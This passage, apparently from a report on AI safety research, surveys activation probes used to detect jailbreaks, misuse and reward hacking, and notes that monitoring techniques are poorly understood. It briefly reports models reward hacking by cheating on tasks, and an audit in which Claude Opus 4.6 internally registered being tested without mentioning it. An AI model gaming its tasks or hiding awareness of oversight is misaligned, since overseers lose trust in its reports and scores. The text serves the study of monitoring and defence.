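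Kramár and colleagues also found that combining a probe with a language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is close to the design that the LASR team had advised against for deployment. But Google's probe detects attack requests, which are what Google wants to find, so a confident answer can settle the case, whereas a high-stakes label only calls for another check. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in Gemini, although they did not specify which version Google uses.

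In 2025 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for detecting jailbreaks and harmful requests, which McKenzie and colleagues described as concurrent with their own. It also puts a probe in front of a language model, and according to Kramár and colleagues it keeps most of the language model's accuracy with little more computation than the probe alone needs. Cunningham's probe takes the highest value of a moving average, much like the LASR design that Google adopted, so the LASR and Anthropic teams seem to have reached similar ideas separately.

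Researchers have since used probes to monitor the AI's own behaviour, which the LASR team had left to future work. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on its task. Goodfire proposes running these probes in real time. The paper is connected to the LASR work through its general approach and through Ekdeep Singh Lubana, a senior author who gave the LASR team guidance. It is still uncertain how far such monitors can be trusted. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), researchers poorly understand the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques.

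Inspecting activations directly has nevertheless become more urgent. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. That weakens the kind of monitoring that the cohort's other paper, *CoT Red-Handed*, studied.

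A probe detects only one property, which its makers chose in advance. McKenzie and colleagues counted this as a drawback, since nobody will think of every risk. A newer Anthropic method, described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead trains one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which Claude internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention it.
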